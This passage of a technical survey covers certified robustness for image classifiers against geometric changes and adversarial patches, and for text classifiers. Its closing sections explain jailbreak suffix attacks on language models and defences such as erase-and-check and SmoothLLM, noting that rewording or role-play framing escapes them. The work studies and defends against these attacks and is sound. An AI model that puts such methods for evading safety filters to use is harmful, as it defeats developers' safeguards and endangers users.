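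The program bounds this distance using a second, finer grid of angles. It measures the distance at n angles between each pair of neighbouring main angles, then adds an allowance for how fast the distance can change between measurements. The network has to vote only at the N main angles. The following results are for CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10° and brightness changes of up to 10%.

| N | n | Average bound on interpolation error | Certified, σ = 0.05 | Certified, σ = 0.12 |
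|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 3.4% |

With 10,000 votes and noise of σ = 0.05, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.16, so certification fails on almost every image when the average error bound is 0.322. More noise allows a larger radius and a coarser grid, but obscures more of the image. The best result uses very little noise and a very fine grid.

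This is harder on ImageNet. A very small rotation would move a 224×224 version of the black-and-white picture about 18 times as far as it moves the 32×32 version, so the angles would have to be much closer together or the balls much larger. The ImageNet results for rotation use σ = 0.5.

### Certified accuracy as the range grows

Li, Rimanic and colleagues tested networks beyond the ranges they were trained for, using 500 images per dataset. The table includes one smoothed network for each transformation on each dataset. The figures for networks under attack are the lowest results from up to three attacks, including random search.

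| Dataset and change | Limit | Ordinary network, attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 30° | 21.4% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| | 40° | 8.8% | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| | 50° | 5.0% | 57.8% | 48.2% |
| | 60° | 3.2% | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 30% | 51.2% | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| | 50% | 21.2% | 54.8% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 40% | 42.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
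| | 55% | 14.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet, rotation (and 20% brightness) | 30° | 21.2% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| | 45° | 16.2% | 33.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, scaling (and 30% brightness) | 30% | 8.8% | 36.0% | 23.4% |
| | 50% | 7.0% | 26.6% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet, brightness | 40% | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| | 50% | 5.2% | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, contrast (and 40% brightness) | 40% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |
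| | 50% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 45.0% |

For brightness changes, certified accuracy is within 0.4 points of accuracy under attack, so the certified bound is nearly tight. For contrast changes, certified accuracy falls much faster than accuracy under attack as the perturbation grows. On ImageNet, increasing the contrast perturbation from 40% to 50% lowers certified accuracy by 16 points and accuracy under attack by less than one point.

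The CIFAR-10 network for rotations has a clean accuracy of 82.0%, which is 6.6 points below the ordinary network's. At a limit of 60°, attacks lower accuracy by another 35.2 points, and 9.4 points remain undecided. Most of the loss is therefore real vulnerability. Most of the undecided images are probably robust, because 100 random tries across 120° leave few angles far from a tested one.

On ImageNet, the noise used for smoothing causes the largest loss of accuracy. Clean accuracy is 74.4% for the ordinary network and 46.2% for the smoothed one. With rotations of up to 30° and no change of brightness, attacks lower the smoothed network's accuracy to 37.8%, and 30.4% of images have certificates. The ordinary network scores 37.0% under the same threat model, so smoothing provides certificates but raises accuracy under attack by only 0.8 percentage points. Under attacks that only scale the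 image, the ordinary network is more accurate, at 49.8% compared with 36.4% for the smoothed one.

### Several changes at once

An attacker who can combine transformations is much stronger. Blur, brightness, contrast and shifts still compose when applied together, so one smoothing proof covers all four. On ImageNet, Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified 51.6% of images for blur with a squared radius of up to 36, and 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels. For all four changes together, they certified 32.8%, even with tighter limits of 10 for blur, 10 pixels for shifts and 20% for brightness and contrast. Accuracy under attack was 47.4%, so 14.6% of images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. This gap is harder to interpret than the one for rotation alone, because the attack's 100 random tries cover only a small part of a space with several parameters.

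A rotation combined with a small pixel perturbation models an attacker who rotates the image imprecisely. The certified accuracies below are for rotations of up to 30°.

| Change allowed | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation and 20% brightness | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Rotation, 20% brightness and an ℓ2 change of 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

The pixel change lowers accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and barely affects it on ImageNet, probably because of the noise level. The small balls used for CIFAR-10 leave little room for the pixel change after the interpolation error, whereas 0.05 is a tenth of σ on ImageNet. The same change lowers the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 9.0% to 0.4%.

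### Moving cameras and a second sensor

When a camera moves, nearer parts of the scene move farther in the picture, so the change is more than a rotation or shift of the whole picture. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends DeepG's approach to flat objects such as road signs and runways. Any two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that gives each pixel's new position as a fraction whose denominator depends on depth. If a camera has a focal length of 200 pixels and a picture 224 pixels wide, turning it sideways by one degree moves the centre of the picture by about 3.5 pixels and the edge by about 4.6.

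The program bounds each pixel with several linear pieces instead of one line, and passes these bounds to a verifier. Durand and colleagues found that some VNN-COMP networks were systematically weak to such camera movements. They also found vulnerabilities in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. The proof assumes a flat, unobstructed scene, but if the camera only turns about its own centre, the formula holds for any scene.

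For scenes with depth, *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a three-dimensional model made of soft blobs and computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's brightness as the camera moves. In its example, a camera viewing a Lego bulldozer shifts by 10 centimetres. The bounds loosen when it is uncertain which blob lies in front. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) instead starts from the image and computes a certified range for the camera's position and orientation.

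Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The attacker may turn the car ahead or change its distance, which alters both inputs. The method adds separate noise to each sensor and takes the median of the detector's outputs. Let M be the largest gap between a possible input and the nearest sampled one, measured separately for the camera and the LiDAR. The guaranteed confidence is then the lowest value, over the sampled positions, of the percentile

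Φ(−√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²))

If the two ratios M/σ are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1, and the guarantee drops from the median to the 16th percentile.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the best certified detection rate for rotations was 100%. The certified score for how well the predicted box overlaps the car was 53.23%. The reported improvement over the single-sensor models was the same size, which implies that they scored zero. The proof assumes that, within each small step of angle or distance, the largest distortion occurs at an end of the step. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption by experiment but did not prove it, so the certificates are conditional on it.

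### Changes without a formula

Many realistic changes, such as zoom blur and pixelation, have no simple formula. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a second network to imitate them, and certifies fewer images for them than for changes that compose.

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) estimate natural variation from data. For each image, they find the 500 most similar training images and add noise only along the directions in which those images differ. For recognising smiles in photographs, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

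The comparison is biased towards the new method. Its σ multiplies the spread of the neighbours' values, which is at most about one half for values between 0 and 1, so the same σ means much less noise per pixel. The networks were also not trained on noisy images, and ordinary smoothing does badly without that training. More seriously, the proof assumes that the noise is always based on the original image's neighbours. A deployed program would receive only the altered image and use that image's neighbours instead, so the certificate does not cover it.

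None of these methods certifies a classifier against fog, snow, lens flare or moving shadows, and robustness to simpler changes does not reliably carry over to them. Li, Rimanic and colleagues took smoothed networks built for combined blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, and tested them on 19 kinds of severe corruption. On average, these networks were more accurate than ordinary ones, with 67.4% against 53.9% on CIFAR-10 and 21.9% against 18.3% on ImageNet. However, they were less accurate than ordinary networks in fog on both datasets.

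## Adversarial patches of growing size

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image in which the attacker can set every pixel to any value, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The usual example is a printed sticker on a road sign. In the standard threat model, the patch is a single square, and the defender knows its maximum width but not its position. The perturbation radius is therefore the patch's width in pixels or its share of the image. Like the radius in certificates for altered words, it limits how many parts of the input change rather than how much each one changes.

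On a 224×224 ImageNet photograph, a patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the picture. It contains 3,072 colour values, and changing each from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 change of 55, far beyond the radii of about 3 that randomized smoothing reaches. But the other 98% of the photograph is unchanged, and the patch can be in only 37,249 positions, so a defender can cover each one in turn.

### Masking the image twice

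PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, blanks out parts of the image with square masks and works with any classifier. At least one mask must cover the whole patch, wherever it is. If a new mask starts every s pixels, the closest one that starts at or before the patch's left edge can start up to s − 1 pixels before it, so a patch of width p needs masks of width p + s − 1. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses masks 9 pixels wide that start every 5 pixels for 32×32 images and a patch 5 pixels wide. Six rows of six masks cover the image.

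The program classifies an image in up to three steps:

1. It labels 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority label and adds a second mask, trying all 36 positions. If the copy's label never changes, the program returns that label.
3. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

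Suppose the network labels the unaltered photograph "panda" under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. Then no patch can change the program's answer. Some mask M covers the patch and hides everything the attacker did, so every copy that includes M looks the same as it would without the attack, and the network still labels it "panda".

The program cannot return "gibbon" in step 1, because the copy with M has the label "panda". It cannot return "gibbon" in step 2 either, because M is one of the second masks, and adding M changes the label back to "panda". If "panda" is the majority label, every dissenting copy therefore fails the test in step 2, and step 3 returns "panda". If "panda" is not the majority label, the copy with M is one of the dissenting copies. Its label stays "panda" under every second mask, so step 2 returns "panda".

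Certification checks every pair of masks on the unaltered image. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions, 36 on copies with one mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 on copies with two different masks. Classifying an image takes 36 predictions if the labels agree in step 1, and never more than 666. Using more and smaller masks hides less of the image, but doubling the number of masks roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

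### Patches covering 1% to 3% of ImageNet photographs

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare PatchCleanser with their own method, which needs only one round of masking. Both methods use the same kind of vision transformer, trained on images with random squares blanked out.

| Patch area | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | CertMask, clean | CertMask, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
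| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 84.5% | 74.0% |

The unprotected transformer has a clean accuracy of 84.8%, so either defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about one point or less. Smoothing and certified training reduce clean accuracy far more in the norm-based threat models. Networks apparently learn to recognise an object with a piece missing much more easily than one under heavy noise.

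CertMask arranges its masks so that each possible patch is hidden by k of them, usually six. It then classifies a copy of the image with each mask applied. If the labels disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, CertMask returns that label, assuming it comes from the copies with the patch hidden. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

However, the theorems in *CertMask* concern where the masks are placed and do not prove that this voting rule returns the correct label. Suppose there are 100 masks and six of them hide the patch. An attacker who changes 93 of the other 94 labels to "gibbon" and leaves one as "panda" gives "panda" seven votes. No label then has exactly six votes, and the program returns "gibbon". Checking each mask separately on the unaltered image cannot rule this out, so CertMask's certified accuracies are not proven lower bounds. PatchCleanser's 62.1% has a complete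 proof. Lyu and colleagues also cite 64.9% at the same patch size for an earlier defence with better training on masked images.

A single round of masking can require more computation than two. By the formula in *CertMask*, its setting for 2% patches requires 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks requires 666 predictions.

### Detecting a patch instead of recovering the label

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, which means that the program returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection requires less of the network because it guarantees only that the program raises an alarm if a patch has made the label wrong. The program labels the full image and the 36 copies that each have one mask, and raises an alarm if any label differs. If all 36 masked copies of the unaltered photograph are labeled "panda", a patch that changes the full image's label to "gibbon" always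 triggers the alarm, because the copy whose mask hides the patch is still labeled "panda".

After an alarm, the system has no reliable label and needs a fallback, such as a human inspector. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can therefore do so by triggering alarms. False alarms are also common. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tested this rule on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches and a transformer with 82.5% clean accuracy. The rule certified 69.3% of the images, but raised an alarm on 16.0% of the unaltered images that were classified correctly.

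HiCert also certifies images that the network mislabels under some masks, provided the network's confidence in every such wrong label is below a threshold. In return, it also raises an alarm whenever a masked copy has the same label as the full image but a confidence below the threshold. An attacker may be able to avoid a disagreement by making the full image's label match a masked copy's wrong label. But if that copy's mask hides the patch, the attacker can't raise the copy's confidence, and the low confidence triggers the alarm.

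With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 82.0% of the images, almost all of those the network classifies correctly. But it raises false alarms on 48.6% of the correctly classified images. Only 42.4% of all images are both certified and free of false alarms, compared with 69.3% for the simpler rule. A detector that always raised the alarm would certify every image, so certified accuracy for detection means little without the false alarm rate.

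### From 16 to 112 pixels

Zhou and colleagues also varied the patch width while keeping the number of masks at 36. The mask widths below follow from PatchCleanser's formula.

| Patch width | Share of image | Mask width | Certified, simple detection | Certified, HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 50 pixels | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 64 pixels | 69.3% | 82.0% |
| 112 pixels | 25.0% | 130 pixels | about 47% | over 73% |

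Certified accuracy falls as patches grow because the masks grow with them. The certificate depends only on how the network labels masked copies of the unaltered picture, and at a patch width of 112 pixels, a single mask hides a third of the picture. Zhou and colleagues inspected images that even HiCert could not certify and found two main types. Some contain objects of two classes, so when one object is masked, the network labels the picture by the other. Others contain a single object that looks like something else when partly hidden.

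Certified recovery declines more than detection as patches grow, because the label must stay the same under two masks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser from 2024, certifies 63.5% of ImageNet images for 16-pixel patches and 53.4% for 32-pixel patches. This drop of 10.1 points compares with 2.4 points for simple detection on a different network. Lyu and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified almost nothing when patches were 130 pixels wide. With 36 masks, a patch of that size requires masks 145 pixels wide, and two of them can cover three quarters of the image.

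CertMask's reported certified accuracy is about 67% against a patch 130 pixels wide, but another experiment in the same paper suggests this figure is too high. Widening the masks from 40 to 120 pixels lowered certified accuracy from 76% to 62%. A 130-pixel patch needs even wider masks, so certified accuracy should be below 62%.

Real attacks give some idea of how many uncertified images are vulnerable. The *MRCert* experiments include patches optimised on 500 ImageNet photographs.

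| Patch width | Unprotected network, attacked | PatchCURE, attacked | PatchCURE, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 14.6% | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| 32 pixels | 0.0% | 62.2% | 53.4% |

The undecided share grows from about 4 to about 9 points. These figures are rough because the certified accuracies come from a larger set of images. An attack designed to defeat double masking might also break more images. For simple detection with 32-pixel patches, attacks evaded the alarm on almost every ImageNet image without a certificate, so certified robustness there is very close to true robustness.

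### Where voting runs out

An older family of defences has the network classify small pieces of the image and counts each label as a vote. In one common design, the network labels 224 versions of a photograph, each showing only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, and the program returns the label with the most votes. A patch p pixels wide touches p + 18 strips, and the proof assumes that the attacker controls all of their votes.

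A 32-pixel patch therefore controls 50 votes, and a 96-pixel patch controls 114, more than half. This proof cannot certify any image against patches 94 or more pixels wide, even if the network labels every strip correctly. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracies of 46.1%, 41.0% and 37.0% on ImageNet for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. Clean accuracy is 70.3%, well below PatchCleanser's, because a narrow strip contains much less information than a photograph with two holes.

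CostCert can certify larger patches because it guarantees only that the correct label stays among the k labels with the most votes. Suppose all 224 strips are labeled "panda" and a 96-pixel patch lets an attacker control 114 of them. "Panda" keeps 110 votes, so another label can overtake it. Pushing "panda" into third place would take at least 110 votes for each of two other labels, or 220 in total, but the attacker controls only 114, so "panda" stays in the top two.

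PatchGuard, an earlier method, checks each rival label separately and in effect lets the attacker use the same 114 votes for every rival. With a patch 96 pixels wide, it certifies no images, even for the top ten labels. CostCert certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of images at that width, depending on the dataset and whether the guarantee covers the top five or top ten labels. Its tighter proof accounts for the entire difference, but still does not provide the stronger guarantee for a single label.

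### Traffic signs

Masks are a particular problem for traffic signs, because a small symbol in the centre often determines the class. Saxena and colleagues tested double masking against a patch covering 2.4% of the image on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. With ordinary training, a small five-layer network misclassified about 3% of the signs when one mask covered part of the border, but 50% to 59% when it covered part of the centre. Hiding the digits makes speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

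Mask-aware training trains the network on signs covered by random pairs of the masks that the defence will use. Half the time, the program draws the first mask from the sixteen nearest the centre. The defence does not change, so the proof still holds. All the accuracies below, except the certified ones, are for the network with double masking on.

| Network and training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
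|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, ordinary | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Five-layer network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The gain of more than 50 points comes with a loss of at most 2.4 points of clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the masking defence lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on patched signs from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the model misclassifies so many masked signs.

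However, the comparison exaggerates how much the new training improves on standard practice. PatchCleanser is normally used with networks trained on images with random squares blanked out, and the ordinary networks in this study had no such training. The study therefore shows that a network needs training on masked signs, but not how much it gains from training on the defence's own masks rather than random squares.

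The accuracies under attack are also less informative than the certified ones. Saxena and colleagues optimised each patch against the undefended network at one random position. An attacker who knew about the masks and could choose the position might succeed far more often, so many of the signs in the 25.7-point gap between 85.7% and 60.0% may be vulnerable. All the patches were digital, whereas a printed sticker also has to work at different distances and in different light. The test used 2,000 of the 12,630 available images, which gives the certified accuracies a standard error of about one point. Each network was trained only once.

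### When the patch does not fit the assumption

A patch one pixel wider than the defender assumed is enough to void a masking certificate. On the 32×32 signs, neighbouring masks cover columns 0 to 8 and 5 to 13, so a six-pixel-wide patch on columns 4 to 9 stays partly visible in every masked copy. If the defender assumes a larger patch, the certificate also covers all smaller ones, but the wider masks leave fewer images certified. Zhou and colleagues point out in the CostCert paper that masking methods usually need the patch's size and shape before they can generate the masked copies. Voting over fixed strips is more flexible, because a program can work out afterwards how large a patch each image withstands.

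Several patches close together count as one if they all fit inside the assumed square. Two patches far apart require two masks to hide them and two more to check the result, so the model must predict the correct label under every choice of four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 choices, about 100 times as many as for one patch.

The *MRCert* experiments show how quickly certified accuracy falls as the number of masks rises. MRCert requires an unaltered image to keep its label under three masks because it is also meant to certify images that already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues also measured agreement under four masks, the condition for recovery from two patches.

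| Masks the label must survive | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Two (PatchCURE, one patch) | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| Three (MRCert, one patch) | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Four (two patches) | 38.7% | 15.6% |

Against two patches of 48 pixels, neither PatchCURE nor a leading voting method certified any images. Detection degrades less because it needs only two masks for two patches. In HiCert's tests with two patches or with rectangular ones, certified accuracy changed by at most 2% and false alarms rose modestly.

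Whether a mask can cover a patch depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip of 8×128 pixels has the same area as a 32×32 square, but it does not fit inside a mask 64 pixels wide. A defender can add masks for long rectangles, but this requires more predictions and hides more pixels. Other physical attacks are harder to cover with a mask. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit et al., 2025) lists attacks that use printed clothing and projected light as well as patches and stickers. When light falls across a whole sign, no part of the sign is left unaltered for the network to classify.

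## Altered words and language-model prompts

Most threat models for text count the words or tokens that an attacker changes, because text has no equivalent of a step in pixel brightness. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The simplest measure is the number of substitutions, which is the ℓ0 size of the change. Even a small radius covers an enormous number of texts. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, a 100-token text has about 2 × 10¹⁹ versions that differ from it by exactly three substitutions.

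Counting substitutions only works for texts of equal length. Adding a word at the front shifts every other word by one position, so a position-by-position comparison shows differences almost everywhere. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, so the added word gives a distance of 1. Research on prompts often measures the length of an added suffix instead. Some proofs work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network, and let the attacker shift each number slightly.

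Most certificates for text cover a classifier's label, such as "spam", or a safety filter's decision on a prompt, and few cover the text that a language model then generates.

### Hiding most of the words

Random ablation adapts randomized smoothing to substitutions. Instead of adding noise, the program makes many copies of a text, each showing a random k of the n tokens and hiding the rest, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who replaces r tokens can only affect the copies that show at least one of them. The share of copies that show none is

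ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. These copies look the same before and after the attack, so their votes cannot change. In the worst case, all the other copies voted for the correct label before the attack and vote against it afterwards. A correct label that started with a share p then keeps at least p − (1 − ρ). In a two-way decision it still wins if this is more than one half, so the certificate requires

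p > 3/2 − ρ

For a text of 100 tokens with 10 shown in each copy, the formula gives these thresholds.

| Altered tokens | Copies showing none of them | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 91.6% |
| 6 | 52.2% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 46.7% | impossible |

With seven altered tokens, more than half of the copies include at least one, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. Showing only five tokens per copy raises the limit from six alterations to twelve, but the classifier then has to classify the text from five tokens. If each copy shows half of the tokens or more, a single altered token can affect at least half of the votes, and no certificate is possible.

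### Words added and removed

The count assumes that hidden tokens leave a gap, so every visible token keeps its position. An inserted word shifts all the words after it, so the copies no longer match even when the new word is hidden. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that one inserted word therefore voids a substitution certificate. Their method deletes words without leaving gaps, so texts of different lengths can produce identical copies.

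Suppose the program deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and the correct one of two labels gets 95% of the votes. If an attacker inserts r words, all of them are deleted from a fraction 0.9^r of the copies, and those copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original. The correct label therefore keeps at least 0.95 × 0.9^r of the votes, which is more than half for up to six insertions. For substitutions, the ablation formula applies with ρ = 0.9^r and allows five. If the attacker only deletes words, the limit is 21, because each deleted word was already missing from about 90% of the copies. If the attacker can mix all three kinds of edit, the limit is five edits.

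The table gives results on five datasets. The last column lists the largest radius that a unanimous vote could certify at the chosen deletion rate.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean, ordinary | Clean, smoothed | Median radius | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
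| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

For spam and unreliable news, at least half of the texts reach the largest possible radius, so the deletion rate limits the certificate more than the classifier does. Film reviews do worst, probably because a single adjective can decide whether a review is favourable. A larger radius is not always desirable for reviews, because a certificate for two edits covers every pair of edits, including one that inserts "not" and reverses the meaning.

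Huang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset, with the deletion rate at 90%. On news topics, a word-replacement attack lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 29.0% and the smoothed classifier's from 92.0% to 54.4%. Some other results are less informative because an attack that ran for ten minutes without success counted as a failure. On satirical news, one attack that can also insert words timed out on every text, so the smoothed classifier's unchanged accuracy of 93.2% does not show that it is robust.

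Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and stay recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length. Keeping about 20 words means deleting 80% of a 100-word text but 95% of a 400-word text, and the higher rate raises the largest possible radius from 3 to 13. An attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate, so the proof covers every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the radius.

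The change raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. The paper also reports that the median number of texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the *CERT-ED* results, each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by more than a million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

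Both methods certify a classifier's label, with 95% confidence instead of the 99.9% usual for images. Edit distance is also only a proxy for similarity in meaning, as *AdaptDel* acknowledges. A paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning, which puts it far outside these radii.

### Erasing what the attacker added

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some automated attacks search for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that has this effect when appended to a harmful request. The attacker doesn't need to hide the change from human readers, so the string can be longer than the request.

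*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defense against adversarial strings appended to a prompt. The procedure runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on versions without the last token, the last two tokens and so on, up to d tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appended at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so a request that the filter flags on its own will still be flagged with the suffix added.

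The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful requests, and it does not fall as d grows. It was 92% on 520 requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller network fine-tuned for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests.

Larger perturbations require more computation instead. The number of versions grows in proportion to d for a suffix, n·d for one block inserted anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, (n·d)^k for k separate blocks, and n^d for tokens scattered anywhere. The counts for a received prompt of 100 tokens are as follows.

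| Where the attacker may add tokens | Shortened versions, d = 6 | Shortened versions, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 6 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 585 | 1,810 |
| At arbitrary places | 1.3 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

On the test prompts, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover one inserted block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.3 seconds with d = 2, 4.6 seconds with d = 4, and 28 seconds with d = 6.

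Each extra version also adds a chance of a false alarm. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the program still passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. For inserted blocks, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as d grew, while DistilBERT, whose training included shortened harmless prompts, stayed at 98.3%.

Without erasing, the DistilBERT filter let through every harmful request once an attack had added 20 tokens. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions brought detection back above 90% and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, although the certificate requires checking all of them.

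The proof covers the filter's classification of harmful requests, not the language model's output. It also requires the original request to appear unchanged in the prompt. If the attacker rewords the request, erasing cannot restore the original, and detection depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording as harmful. A long role-playing story around the request can also exceed any d that is practical to compute.

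### A guarantee that depends on the attack string

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies a majority vote to a language model's responses. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A second program, the judge, labels each response as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority. The method relies on attack suffixes being fragile. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters reduced the success rate of one leading attack to below 1%.

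The guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. A random copy is then harmless with probability α, the chance that at least k of the changed characters fall within the suffix. SmoothLLM succeeds if at least half of the N copies are harmless, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that.

In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 24 characters per copy alters ten suffix characters on average. When k is 8, α is 86% and ten copies give a success probability of 99.9%. When k is 12, α drops to 25% and the success probability to 8%. The attacker determines k by choosing the suffix, so the defender cannot know which figure applies. Unlike a norm-ball certificate, which covers every change up to a stated size, this certificate covers a single string with an assumed weakness.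 It applies to the response the user receives, but only as the judge classifies it.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two language models with seven billion parameters. Attack success fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. For one model and attack, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

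On this curve, the attack success rate never falls below about 1.3%, however many characters change. The guarantee therefore allows a share ε of the copies with k or more changes to remain harmful, which multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. The worked example first sets ε to 5% as the acceptable risk. The curve then gives k = 6, the smallest number of changes that keeps attack success below 5%.

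The new assumption fits the data better, but ε still comes from attacks already run. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that a sturdier attack, which rewrites the prompt in ordinary language, would need a larger k for the same ε. The result is a forecast for attacks similar to those tested, and a new attack can invalidate it.

### A certified radius that the proof does not support

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, return to random ablation. They hide tokens of the user's message by blocking the model's attention to them, but never hide the system prompt and chat template, the fixed text that an application puts around the message. They also fine-tune the model, Llama 3 8B, on partly hidden prompts. The defense decides whether to refuse or comply by taking a vote across the model's responses to partly hidden copies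 of the prompt.

With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of a leading suffix attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Two other attacks fell from 68.9% to 0.8% and from 72.1% to 1.5%. These measurements cover three known attacks and do not depend on the theorem, unlike the average certified radius of 14.6 tokens that the paper reports against the suffix attack in the same setting.

The theorem certifies r altered tokens if the winning verdict leads by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the last line of its proof requires a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ), which for two verdicts is the condition derived above. With 70% of the tokens visible, one altered token appears in 70% of the copies and can overturn a unanimous vote. Cheng and colleagues describe such a case, a model that changes its verdict whenever a trigger token appears in its input, and the theorem as stated would certify that model.

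The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii that the proof's condition allows. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, measures here how well the model still works.

| Tokens visible | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
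| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

The recommended setting of 70% therefore has no certificate. Even the mistaken formula cannot produce the reported average, because it gives a radius of at most 7 with 100,000 unanimous votes and 70% of the tokens visible.

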